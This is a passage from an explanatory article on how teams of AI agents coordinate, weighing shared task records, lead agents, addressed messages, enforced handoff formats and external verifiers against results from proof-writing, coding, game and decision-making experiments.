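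A correct proof also doesn't show how close the team is to finishing. On 13 October, Axiom's agents produced code all day but completed only one milestone task. The remaining tasks were so large that the agents couldn't tell which of their smaller proofs mattered. Axiom split the tasks further and required agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the result. So the team still needed explanations of what to prove and why, even though it no longer had to argue about whether a proof was valid.

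### What each design choice costs

A shared record of tasks prevents agents from duplicating work without requiring them all to talk. If ten agents each pick one of ten tasks at random, they cover on average:

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 tasks

When several agents repeat the same work, other tasks go undone. Copies of one model may divide tasks worse than if they chose at random, because they tend to think of the same thing. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Ten agents can cover ten tasks if they claim them in a shared list.

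The drawback is that someone has to keep the record current and agents have to read it. A handbook is much easier to ignore if agents can work without it. The proof teams probably avoided the Village's problem because their agents went to the record to get their next task.

The coding company Cursor argues for organizing agents in tiers of small units rather than in teams where everyone talks to everyone. A second-hand account, *Cursor Agent Swarms*, compares its old and new systems on the same task with the same model. The old system produced three duplicate database packages and 64,305 lines of code, while the new one, in which planners write down their decisions for others, produced 9,908. Merge conflicts fell from over 70,000 to under 1,000. But submitted changes also fell, from 68,000 to 1,000, so conflicts per change may hardly have declined.

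A lead reduces the number of links between agents. A team of 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs, but only 999 links if each helper talks only to the lead. The lead can become a bottleneck, though. If every helper asked one question an hour, the lead would have to answer one every 3.6 seconds. The November proof shows that a lead with 999 helpers can work when a database carries most of the information, but it had no team without a lead for comparison. In Anthropic's game experiment, putting one agent in charge as CEO made little difference.

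Naming a message's recipient takes almost no effort and saves other agents from reading it. Sreedhar and colleagues' meeting organisers read about a tenth as much when they received only the messages they needed. The risk is that another agent needed the message too. Naming a recipient also doesn't guarantee an answer. In CooperBench, questions went unanswered even though there were only two agents. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents in the game Minecraft could message each other directly and sent about 5,900 messages in three hours. They set up permits and a ration ledger, but spent the time in crowded shelters, short of food.

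The murder-mystery experiment showed that requiring an agent to answer has more effect than only addressing it by name, but this requirement can interrupt the recipient or leave the sender waiting. The form of the question may reduce these problems. In some of CooperBench's successful runs, one agent proposed alternatives that specified exactly what each agent would do, so its partner only had to choose. Programs can also enforce a format for work passed between agents. *Maat* (2026) proposes rejecting work if a required field is missing, and checking that names and other details stay consistent from one agent to the next. In principle, these checks address withheld and ignored information, but an agent could fill in every field and still leave out an important fact.

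Outside checks have the best record in these cases, but they are also the most demanding. Someone must state the goal precisely enough for a program to test, and running the tests takes a lot of computing power. When Martin's team ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing capacity. Axiom's engineers had to let agents reuse each other's checked results because Lean couldn't check everything fast enough. Google now sells a combination of these ideas. Its *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents with a shared message board and a verifier.

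Many jobs have no such check. A team deciding whether to hire someone or buy a building has to rely on its members to share what they know and take each other seriously. Anthropic tested decisions like these with groups of four agents, each holding some of the facts. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other Claude models. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%.
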